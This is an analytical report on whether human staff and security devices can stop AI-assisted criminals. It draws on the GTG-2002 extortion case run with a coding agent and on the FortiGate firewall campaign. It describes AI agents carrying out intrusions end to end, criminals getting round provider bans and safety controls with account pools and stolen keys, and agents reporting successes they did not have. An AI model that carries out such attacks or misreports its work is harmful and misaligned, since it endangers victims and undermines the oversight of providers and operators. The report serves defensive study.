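# Human intervention and physical devices as defences against criminals who use AI

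## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Organisations protect their computers, accounts and money with both human work and equipment. Analysts look for signs of a break-in, technicians install security updates, and finance staff check payment requests before money leaves. Firewalls filter network traffic, while login-code generators and security keys help prove that the right person is logging in. For decades criminals also worked largely by hand, helped by self-copying programs such as worms and viruses. In the 2020s they gained language models, which write fluent messages and working code, and then AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little or no human input between them. A common claim, which predates these tools, is that defences that rely on people and equipment do not work against criminals who have them.

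### A claim from 2015

Dilek, Çakır and Aydın (2015), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Combating Cyber Crimes*, reviewed research on using AI against cybercrime. They began from the premise that physical devices and human intervention are not enough to monitor and protect computer infrastructure. They used both terms narrowly. Physical devices meant "sensors and detectors" that pick up activity on a network, and human intervention meant the work of analysts who identify the type of attack and choose a response. They believed analysts could not keep up with the pace and number of attacks, so they proposed software that learns what normal behaviour looks like, detects departures from it and responds in real time.

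The review by Dilek and colleagues covers defenders' use of AI, including neural networks, genetic algorithms and detection software modelled on the immune system, mostly against worms and viruses. Criminals' use of AI was not yet the issue. Only one sentence, near the end, concerns defenders' need for better AI than offenders have. Dilek and colleagues took it from Tyugu's *Artificial intelligence in cyber defense* (2011), which starts from the premise that people cannot handle the speed and data volumes of network defence without considerable automation.

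The 2015 review offers little evidence for its premise. It cites papers from 2005 and 2006, and the experiments it collects measure how well prototypes spot attacks (a 2013 system caught over 97.5% of them, within two or three seconds), but none measures how often people or devices fail. The review also acknowledges automation's faults, including false alarms, the blocking of legitimate activity, and attackers who learn how a detector works and disable it. It favours software that would assist people.

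An older essay by Schneier, *The Speed of Security*, made much the same observation, that worms spread worldwide in minutes, but concluded that firewalls and intrusion detectors are only sensors that trained people must watch around the clock. By contrast, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques / Applications in Cyber Defense* (2019) called the human factor the weakest link. Part of this disagreement comes from the word "sufficient". Few defenders would dispute the weak reading, that people and devices need help from automation. The strong reading is that they fail once attackers use AI, so an organisation that relies on them is in effect unprotected, and only this reading needs testing against cases.

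### What people do and what equipment does

A human-dependent defence is a protection that works only if a person notices, judges, approves or repairs something in time. Four jobs are common in these defences. Analysts watch alerts and decide which are real. Technicians patch software, which means installing updates that repair its flaws. Managers and clerks approve payments and requests for access. Almost everyone at some point has to recognise someone by a face, a voice or the style of an email.

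A device-dependent defence relies on a piece of equipment. An edge appliance, such as a firewall or remote-access gateway, sits between an organisation's network and the internet and blocks unwanted traffic. Other devices prove a user's identity, usually as part of multifactor authentication (MFA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password. The bluntest method is separation, where a factory, for example, runs the computers that control its pumps and turbines on a network with no physical link to the outside.

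Human and device defences overlap. A firewall filters well only if someone has configured and patched it. A code generator produces a correct code, but its owner still has to judge whether the page asking for it is genuine. A security key removes that judgement by cryptographically binding its proof to the real website. A break-in blamed on device failure may have resulted from how someone maintained the device, which would need a different remedy.

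Much of the automation that the 2015 review called for has since arrived. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a proposal for autonomous defence, describes the usual arrangement. Monitoring software gathers records from across a network and raises alerts. Human analysts still judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy, and response software then runs prepared scripts.

### How an intrusion unfolds, and how fraud differs

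An intrusion usually begins with a search for targets. The intruder examines an organisation's exposure, meaning the systems, accounts and interfaces that an outsider can reach, chiefly over the internet. The intruder then gets in through an unrepaired flaw, a stolen password or phishing (a message or website that impersonates a trusted party to obtain a login, money or access). The first machine is rarely the valuable one, so the intruder spreads to others, collecting more logins on the way. Security companies measure the time taken to reach the second machine, which they call breakout time. The intrusion ends in theft, extortion or both. The intruder copies data and threatens to publish it, or encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key.

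AI can help at every stage of an attack. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study victims, find flaws, deceive staff, write basic malware and process stolen data. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, but one took place in July 2026. As *BlueSTAR* recounts, AI agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and ran the intrusion from end to end, though no criminal had sent them. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes hostile use of AI from the first search through to the theft of data. Attackers still get in by familiar routes. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months,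 warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that NCSC chief Richard Horne blamed long-tolerated weaknesses, not new methods of attack.

Fraud can succeed without any intrusion. The victim is authorised to move the money but sends it to the wrong person. There is no intrusion for a firewall to block and no second machine for the criminal to reach. Success depends on whether someone believes a message, a voice or a deepfake (AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person). Fraud and intrusion overlap when a deceived employee hands over a login and an intruder uses it.

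In either case, the culprit often remains uncertain. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a way to reduce uncertainty and reject the idea that a case is simply solvable or not. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a single well-supported attribution takes weeks of analysts' work, partly because intruders plant false clues and borrow other groups' tools. Official statements are similarly cautious. In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in a year, and that around three quarters were "believed to be linked" to states. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, pointed out that the FBI blamed no one in particular in its December notice.

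AI may make it even harder to tell criminals from state attackers. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents played five known hacking groups, and argues that attackers who use the same agents look alike in the early stages of an intrusion. The label "criminal" is therefore often provisional, and a method first seen in a state's attacks may be useful evidence of what criminals can do.

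### The race

The simplest model of defence compares times. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set it out for computer networks, and a later article by Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop. The window breaks at once, the alarm takes a second, and the police need about two minutes, so the shop's loss is whatever a thief can carry off in 121 seconds. A system is secure if

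P > D + R,

where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react. In Schwartau's network example detection takes 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a keyboard five, and fixing the problem two more, for a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

Fast detection is no use unless someone responds. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) describes a 2014 case in which the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control he had done so. The plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. without a Swiss Air Force escort, because the air force did not start work until 8 a.m. on weekdays.

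The same paper also reports real timings from a public database of breaches up to 2016. In the 150 cases with an exact figure, defenders took about 198 days on average to discover a breach. Only five cases had an exact time to the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. Four of those also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the theft came first. This sample is far too small to generalise from, but it includes defenders who discovered the breach weeks after the theft even though the intruders were human, so not every late discovery can be attributed to AI.

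Reaction divides usefully into decision and containment. Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading, for example by cancelling a stolen login or isolating a machine, and software can often do it quickly. The decision is the slower part: *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) observes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. The defence then fails if

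attacker's time to the goal < detection + decision + containment.

The example below uses invented numbers. An intruder is trying to reach a customer database, and an analyst needs 90 minutes to confirm the alert and get permission to shut down a server.

| Invented example (minutes) | Attacker's time | Detection | Decision | Containment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder working by hand | 240 | 20 | 90 | 10 | Holds, 120 to spare |
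| AI agent | 40 | 20 | 90 | 10 | Fails by 80 |
| AI agent, instant detection | 40 | 0 | 90 | 10 | Fails by 60 |
| AI agent, automatic decision | 40 | 20 | 1 | 10 | Holds, 9 to spare |
| AI agent, separated network | 130 | 20 | 90 | 10 | Holds, 10 to spare |

Better detectors alone do not let this defender stop the intruder in time, because the delay is in the analyst's decision. Automating that decision does, but it sometimes shuts down a healthy server. Equipment that slows the intruder also works, and it lets the analyst keep working at the same pace. The model does not apply to a defence that prevents entry altogether, because the defender then has no intruder to outpace.

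### The queue

The race model treats each attack as if the defenders had nothing else to do. A second model accounts for their workload. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alert takes 12 minutes to check and each analyst has six hours a day for checking. Each analyst can clear 30 alerts a day, so a team of 15 can clear 450. At 400 alerts a day, the team keeps up except during busy hours. At 600, the backlog grows by 150 a day. After ten working days, 1,500 alerts are waiting, which is more than three days' work. If the team takes them in order, a new alert waits that long before anyone opens it. In the race model, this delay adds to detection time, so even a slow intruder can win. The team could skip some alerts instead, but it might skip the real one. If software could safely dismiss 40% of the 600 daily alerts, the team could handle the remaining 360.

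Unrepaired software flaws form a similar queue. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives an illustration in which AI speeds up one side or both by a factor of four. Without AI, the expected size of the attack surface (the stock of flaws open to attack) is 42.48% on the paper's scale, and attackers exploit 2.06 flaws per unit of time. If AI speeds up only the attackers, the stock rises to 80.54% and the exploitation rate to 13.23, more than six times as high. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the stock does not change.

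Although the stock of flaws is unchanged in that last result, attackers exploit about four times as many per month, because every rate in the model scales with the speed-up. These figures are calculated from a model, not measured on a real network. A follow-up, *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), adds that defensive AI must strengthen the discovery and patching of flaws together to stay ahead of AI-enabled attackers.

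### Why a low success rate can still pay

A criminal who cares only about money has reason to attempt a crime if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost. The break-even success rate is therefore the cost divided by the gain. In a hypothetical fraud that yields $2,000 from each victim, a person who spends $20 worth of time on each attempt must succeed once in 100 tries to break even. If a language model does the work for 10 cents per attempt, one success in 20,000 is enough.

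If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 attempts produce ten victims and $20,000. The attempts would cost $200,000 by hand, a loss of $180,000, but only $1,000 by machine, a profit of $19,000. A training course that halved the success rate would be worthwhile because it would spare five of the ten victims, but the machine-run fraud would still make $9,000. These figures leave out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of arrest, neither of which AI obviously reduces.

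Intruders gain from repetition in another way, because deceiving one employee may be enough. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that entire intrusions become cheaper to repeat once an AI system can run an attack in progress, because each further attack then needs much less human supervision.

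### Speed, scale and persuasiveness

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers' work while leaving their goals much the same. When testing defences, it helps to consider speed and scale separately and to add persuasiveness, which matters most in fraud.

Speed reduces the time an attacker needs. Scale means more attempts, or more victims at once, and it lengthens the defenders' queue even if each attack proceeds at a human pace. Persuasiveness makes a single deception more likely to succeed, for example through a cloned voice or a fluent message in the victim's own language. An attack can have one of these without the others. *BlueSTAR* summarises an espionage campaign, reported by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, that had both speed and scale: an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty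 targets, and its human operators stepped in at only four to six points. A single video call with a fake finance director relies on persuasiveness alone, and may cost the victim more.

The remedies also differ. Automatic containment counters fast attacks, but it does nothing for a clerk who willingly makes a payment requested by a cloned voice. An out-of-band check protects the clerk by confirming the request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply, such as a telephone number already on file. The check works however good the imitation is. Each check takes someone a few minutes, so a flood of fake requests can create a backlog.

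## The 2025 data-extortion campaign run with a coding agent

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations in several countries and blackmail them. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer. Claude Code is built on Anthropic's language model Claude. Anthropic tracks the campaign as GTG-2002. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

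The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Victims had 48 to 72 hours to pay before the penalties began to rise. Anthropic did not name the victims or report whether any of them paid.

### What the agent did and what the criminal kept

The agent worked at every stage of the campaign. The table lists the tasks that Anthropic described and the kind of person a gang would otherwise need for each.

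| Stage | The agent's work | Person it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Scanned thousands of remote-access gateways for vulnerable ones | Someone who searches for weak targets |
| Spreading | Collected logins and identified the most important servers | An intruder who knows corporate networks |
| Avoiding detection | Wrote malicious software and disguised it | A malware developer |
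| Using the haul | Extracted and sorted personal, medical and financial records | An analyst who can read accounts |
| Extortion | Worked out what each victim could pay and wrote the ransom notes | A negotiator |

The criminal set the aim, to make money, and gave the agent a file of standing instructions. The file listed preferred methods and target priorities, and included a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic described these instructions as only a guide. The agent still chose how to enter each network, which data to take and how to word the threats.

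It is less clear how much the criminal did by hand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark repeated in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Yet parts of the company's account describe guidance and "real-time assistance" during live intrusions, which implies that a person was at the keyboard. Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the work in the espionage campaign of November 2025 and counted the points at which people intervened, but it published no such figures for GTG-2002.

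Anthropic disclosed even less about the victims' defences. Some victims evidently had vulnerable gateways facing the internet. Security software sometimes hindered the agent, which had to produce new disguises when the first ones failed. But Anthropic did not report when any victim noticed the intrusion or how its staff responded, so the case cannot show whether a quicker analyst would have stopped the theft.

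### Which limits the agent removed

Extortion on this scale used to take several specialists, whose number and working hours limited how many victims they could extort. Suppose, using invented figures, that each victim requires 200 hours of skilled work. A gang of five, each working 160 hours a month, can handle four victims a month, however many vulnerable networks it finds. If an agent takes over 190 of the 200 hours, one person can handle 16 a month. GTG-2002 would fit this pattern if one person ran all 17 extortions in 160 hours, or a little over nine hours per victim from the break-in to the ransom note.

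Stolen files are of little use to a blackmailer until someone finds the damaging ones and works out how much the owner can afford to pay. A lone thief could copy far more files than one person could read. The agent read the financial records and suggested how much to demand from each victim, so the criminal was no longer limited by the volume of files.

It is harder to judge whether the agent also removed the need for skill. Klein claimed that one sophisticated criminal could now do what had required a team of them, and the standing instructions suggest that the operator already knew how intrusions work. GTG-2002 is therefore better evidence that an agent replaces colleagues than that it turns a novice into an expert. Evidence about novices came later, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It reports that many operators gave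 the AI a general goal and did not understand the networks they were robbing.

In 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. Anthropic judged that AI had cut the cost of an attack while leaving the possible gain largely unchanged, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that criminals once ignored. More AI autonomy did not always mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

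### Later disclosures: faster thefts, and failures

In the 2026 disclosures, the criminals most similar to GTG-2002 are suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data in bulk and demands payment for not leaking it. One affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A defender would have to act on an alert within those hours to prevent this. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all of the work. Customers with sound defences of their own may still have lost data through the provider.

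Other disclosures show the limits of the tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let an intruder skip the second identity check at login. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the attack code, partly because the code contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. The code still worked, but the attack also required a valid password. Google alerted the maker and believes it may have prevented the attack. It also noted that leading models struggle with the complicated access rules in large companies' software.

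Criminals seem to know that agents report successes they have not had. A Russian-speaking gang that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had its agents' findings retested for working access before adding them to its records. The gang also attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. Criminals are also still careless in ordinary ways. One ShinyHunters affiliate left its server's address and several of its own passwords exposed.

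Most misuse is also more modest than GTG-2002. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals who added AI to their existing routines, including a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to work faster and make fewer errors. Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again found that people misusing AI usually combined it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, so their success rate cannot be generalised to all criminals.

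### Bans by the AI provider

As far as Anthropic's account shows, Anthropic ended GTG-2002 by banning the accounts, and neither the victims' staff nor their equipment stopped it. A provider is well placed to do this because the model runs on its servers, where it can examine requests and answers. It may also see the attacks on all 17 victims, while each victim sees only the attack on its own network. After the bans, Anthropic began to build a classifier (software that flags a particular kind of activity) and a second detection method. It also gave partners technical details so they could watch for the same criminal.

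The ban came too late for the organisations that had already lost data. Anthropic did not disclose how long the criminal had been active before it noticed, but two cases from 2026 suggest how long misuse can last. A ShinyHunters affiliate ran further attacks for about three weeks with AI access stolen from a victim. A lone French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen access and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. When a single theft takes three hours, detection after three weeks can protect only later victims.

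Little is public about how much misuse providers catch. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Nobody knows how many similar accounts went unnoticed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking, although this finding also covers only what it could detect.

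### Ways around a ban

A banned criminal can open another account. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using scripts that register paid accounts automatically, and relay software that spreads requests across a pool of accounts with several AI companies. The groups it named were linked to China, but the tools are public. Pooling weakens bans, and it also weakens detection because each company sees only fragments of the operation. OpenAI had the same difficulty with users who switched between models at different stages of their work.

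Stolen access is harder still to police. Companies that build AI into their products connect to the model with an API key, a credential that one program uses to log in to another. A thief who copies the key can sell it or run attacks at the owner's expense. The activity also appears under the owner's name, so cancelling the key cuts off a legitimate customer along with the criminal. Demand is evidently strong. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising a Google report of September 2026, notes that market prices for such credentials more than doubled during the year. In one intrusion, instead of buying a key, the attacker switched on AI services inside the victim's own cloud account.

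Criminals who would rather buy access to AI models than steal it can use illicit resellers, but these resellers can cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins.

Bans do not work at all against open models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers, because the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to agentic offensive frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are software, often built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. Bans probably still make things harder for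 criminals, since the price of stolen keys and the effort GTG-50020 spent on an unreleased model suggest that they value closed models enough to pay or work for them.

### Can outsiders check the providers' reports?

Almost everything known about GTG-2002 comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent the criminal used. The company has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and in presenting its agent as powerful. The ransom note and instruction file in its report are simulated examples, not the originals. The Japan Times (2025) and other outlets attributed the count of 17 victims to the company, so their coverage is not independent evidence. The count may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the victims' names.

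The evidence for the general pattern is better, because some of it comes from victims and from criminals' own machines. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced a suspected financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set AI agents to work there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they took thousands of credentials in under six hours, without an operator having to fix technical problems. Two months later, Google's researchers found a criminal's exposed server that held both an AI attack system and data stolen from victims (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google did not disclose the number of victims. It too has a commercial interest, since it sells AI models and security services, but stolen data on a criminal's server is firmer evidence than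 a provider's reading of its own logs.

Microsoft provided a further check in July 2026 by publishing its own report on an espionage method involving hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic had also observed. That case concerned a suspected Russian state group, not extortionists.

Governments have less commercial interest in these claims than AI providers do, and the British evidence changed during the autumn. The expected surge in attacks had not arrived by September. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with incidents in several sectors. This supports the providers' claims about speed, scale and cost. It gives less support to Anthropic's 2025 warning that defence becomes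 increasingly difficult as AI-run attacks adapt to it. Attackers again exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the agents noisy and easy to detect, though it cautioned that later tools might be quieter.

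## The FortiGate campaign of early 2026: security appliances as the way in

The criminal behind GTG-2002 seems to have known how intrusions work before handing them to an agent. A less skilled attacker used AI to break into networks through their firewalls, taking over more than 600 FortiGate appliances in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The FortiGate, made by the US company Fortinet, is a firewall that often doubles as a gateway for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection through which staff reach internal systems from outside.

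The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026), a post by Amazon's threat intelligence team. The team found a publicly accessible server where the attacker had left attack plans, source code and victims' configuration files unencrypted. Amazon could therefore read the attacker's notes, including those on what had gone wrong. The post names no victims, though, and its recommendations include several Amazon security products.

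### From one password to the whole network

A FortiGate has a management page where an administrator logs in to change its settings. The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management page was open to outside connections, then tried commonly reused passwords. A correct guess was enough to log in if the owner had not set up a second factor. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the FortiGate's software.

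Once in, the attacker copied the device's configuration file, which contained administrators' logins, a map of the internal network and VPN users' passwords in a form the attacker could recover. With those passwords, the attacker could connect to the internal network as an employee would. At several organisations, the attacker took control of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts across a company network, and copied its complete store of login data. In at least one case, the chief administrator's password was either weak or the same as one in the firewall's configuration file.

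The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often destroy backups before encrypting anything, so that victims cannot restore their files without paying. Amazon suspected a financial motive, mainly because the targeting was indiscriminate and the methods were unsophisticated, but it reported no encryption or ransom demand. The number of victims is also uncertain. Some groups of devices evidently belonged to a single large organisation or to a company that manages firewalls for others, so the 600 appliances may have had fewer than 600 owners, or may have served many more customers.

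### How much did AI add?

Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and believed the attacker was one Russian-speaking person or a very small group. The attacker used at least two commercial language models, one to write software and plan attacks and another for advice when stuck inside a network. Once, the attacker gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining systems.

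The attacker's software was poorly made and broke in unusual conditions, though its quantity and variety would normally have suggested a well-funded team. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's security chief presented the case as part of a pattern in which AI lowers "the barrier to entry". The campaign supports that view better than GTG-2002 does, because this attacker could not have written the tools unaided.

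It is harder to tell how much AI contributed to the initial break-ins. The attacker compromised 600 devices in 39 days, about 15 a day, but criminals were scanning the internet and guessing passwords automatically long before language models existed. AI wrote the scripts that organised the work, though someone with slightly more skill could have written them by hand or adapted existing ones. The models probably made more difference after entry, when the attacker had to make sense of an unfamiliar network.

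### Why a firewall is also a target

A firewall faces the internet, so outsiders can always send it traffic. A VPN gateway must also show them a login page, because employees connect from home and from hotels. The management page does not need to be exposed, since administrators can reach it from inside the building or over a separate network, but the device owners in this campaign had left it open to everyone.

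The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), quoted by the security training organisation SANS, says edge devices, which include security appliances, appeal to intruders because of their "extensive reach into an organization's network" and their connections to the systems that manage identities. The configuration files in the FortiGate campaign illustrate this.

Maintenance is often poor as well. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025, describes appliances that run for long periods without a restart and receive updates late. Some organisations leave them out of their routine checks for software flaws. One reason updates come late is that installing them can interrupt the connection of everyone behind the firewall, so technicians need to plan an outage.

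Monitoring is even weaker, because the security software that watches laptops and servers generally does not run on these appliances, which have little storage and keep few records. Security teams often do not collect even those records, because they are bulky and seem to have little value. Mandiant investigated a Chinese-linked espionage group that exploited two previously unknown flaws in the same VPN product within three months, took logins from the appliance's configuration files and used them to move through the network. Poor monitoring delays detection so much that even an intruder working by hand may have more time than they need.

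Large companies with ample security budgets have the same problem. Eclypsium, which sells protection for such equipment, quotes JPMorganChase's head of security, Pat Opet, as calling edge devices "our greatest weakness". Opet said that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were in these devices.

### Where the attacker gave up

The attacker's notes record repeated failures against better-maintained systems. Some owners had patched the service under attack, and others had closed the network ports the attack needed. Sometimes the flaw the attacker tried to exploit did not exist in the victim's version of the software. At one organisation the attacker had already entered, the final notes described the most important systems as "well-protected" and listed no flaw that would give access to them.

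According to AWS, the AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. They could not work out why an attack had failed or devise another, and usually moved on to an easier target. Ordinary maintenance therefore stopped an attacker who was using AI at every stage, sometimes after they had compromised the firewall.

This result may not hold more widely. Amazon did not report how many devices the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate how often a well-configured one resisted attack. Giving up makes sense when trying another target takes almost no effort, but a criminal who wants one particular victim has more reason to persist. The result also depends on the models attackers use. In one large theft among Anthropic's later cases, AI agents did nearly all the work, so an operator's inability to improvise may protect victims less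 than it did in January.

### Did the device fail, or its configuration?

In the FortiGate campaign, the appliances admitted anyone who entered the right password, as their owners had configured them to do. Someone had left the login page open to the internet and a second factor switched off, perhaps years earlier. These were human errors, but they did not happen because AI outpaced a person, as when an analyst is too slow to judge an alert. Once an administrator corrects both settings, a guessed password no longer opens the device, however many guesses a machine can make.

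The product still contributed to the damage. It let owners put the management page on the internet protected only by a password, and it stored other people's passwords in recoverable form, so guessing one password gave attackers many logins. A manufacturer can change such defaults for all its new customers, whereas a warning only helps if each owner acts on it.

In a much larger campaign the same year, known as FortiBleed, the device and its configuration are harder to separate. Constantin (2026), in *FortiBleed*, reported in June that a leak had exposed logins for about 75,000 Fortinet firewalls in 194 countries. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that by October the FBI and the US Secret Service had counted more than 86,000 compromised devices. The criminals tested stolen and common passwords in bulk, sorted the working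 ones by factors such as the victim's revenue, and used the access themselves or sold it to ransomware gangs. At least 12 organisations had their files encrypted. The group spent heavily on AI tools, partly to get around models' safety controls, but it is not clear how many of the break-ins depended on those tools.

Changing passwords is not enough to remove these intruders, because they created their own accounts on the firewalls. Some owners could no longer log in to their equipment, according to *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* (Markovic, 2026).

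Fortinet said the attackers had reused logins from earlier incidents and guessed weak passwords on devices without a second factor, but had used no new flaw, according to VPNCentral's *FortiBleed Credential Campaign Puts Fortinet FortiGate Devices on Alert*. OffSeq's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* traces some of the reused logins to incidents in which flaws in Fortinet's software had let intruders bypass the login. If that is right, some owners who had installed the update were still vulnerable months later, because the update did not change passwords already stolen.

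In other cases the device itself failed. In September, Arghire (2026) reported in *Fortinet Code Execution Flaw Exploited in PivotC2 RAT Attacks* that attackers had exploited a flaw for which Fortinet had issued a patch in January. The flaw let an outsider run code on the appliance without logging in, so a strong password and a second factor were no protection. A month later, Arghire (2026) described in *Exploited Fortinet Bug Linked to Stealthy FortiGate Implant in Telecom Hack* how state-sponsored attackers had used Fortinet flaws to plant hidden software on a telecommunications company's firewall.

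### What share of intrusions begins at the edge?

Software flaws are now the most common way in, according to the two most widely cited annual reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, most of them from 2025. Attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a flaw and 13% by abusing a login. Mandiant's figures for 2025 are 32% and 9%. The 31% and 32% include flaws in every kind of software, not just edge appliances. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often were in business applications from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft.

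Estimates for edge appliances alone vary widely. Eclypsium, citing the full Verizon report, gives a figure of 5% of breaches for VPNs, firewalls, routers and switches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Part of the rise comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also gives 5%, against 84% for servers. A year earlier, SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported a far higher figure, but as a share of attacks that exploited a flaw. The firewall maker Sophos asked ransomware victims where the attack had started, and its figures leave out attacks that began with phishing.

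| Source | Attacks in the count | Share at edge appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 | All breaches | 5% (network devices affected, not always the starting point) |
| SecurityWeek, on Verizon's 2025 report | Attacks that exploited a software flaw | 22%, up from 3% |
| Sophos, 2026 | Ransomware attacks that began with a flaw, a stolen login or password guessing | 21% firewalls, 8% VPNs |

Edge appliances therefore figure in a small minority of all breaches, but in a much larger share of the ransomware attacks that Sophos counted. The statistics don't show whether flaws or poor configuration are the more common cause. In the 2025 cases of Rapid7, another security company, 43.9% began with a valid account that lacked a second factor and 24.6% with an exploited flaw, the reverse of Verizon's order. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's team as attributing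 38% of opportunistic attacks to compromised logins and 29% to unpatched flaws in edge devices.

None of these figures measures the effect of AI. They mostly describe 2025, and Mandiant did not consider breaches that year to be the direct result of AI. Edge appliances were already a common way in for attackers who worked largely by hand.

### The US directive on unsupported devices

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which ordered US federal civilian agencies to get rid of edge devices past their end of support, meaning that the manufacturer no longer looks for defects in them or issues patches. An accompanying fact sheet from CISA, the FBI and Britain's NCSC, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), gives the activities of state attackers, not criminals, as the reason for the order and urges other organisations to follow it voluntarily.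 In 2025 CISA had issued a narrower emergency order, which told agencies to find all their Cisco firewalls of certain types, check them for intruders and disconnect the unsupported ones.

Agencies had to update outdated software on supported devices immediately, where they could do so without disrupting critical work. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that they had three months to complete an inventory and a year to remove devices already past support. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* adds that they had 18 months to replace the rest and 24 months to set up continuous searches for such devices. The main removal deadline is therefore in February 2027, and the deadline for setting up continuous searches is in February 2028.

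The directive would not have stopped the FortiGate campaign. A fully supported firewall with an open management page and a guessable password complies with the rule on support but still lets the attacker in. The directive addresses known flaws that will never be patched and that administrators cannot correct through settings. The inventory could help with both problems, because an organisation cannot secure a firewall it has forgotten it owns.

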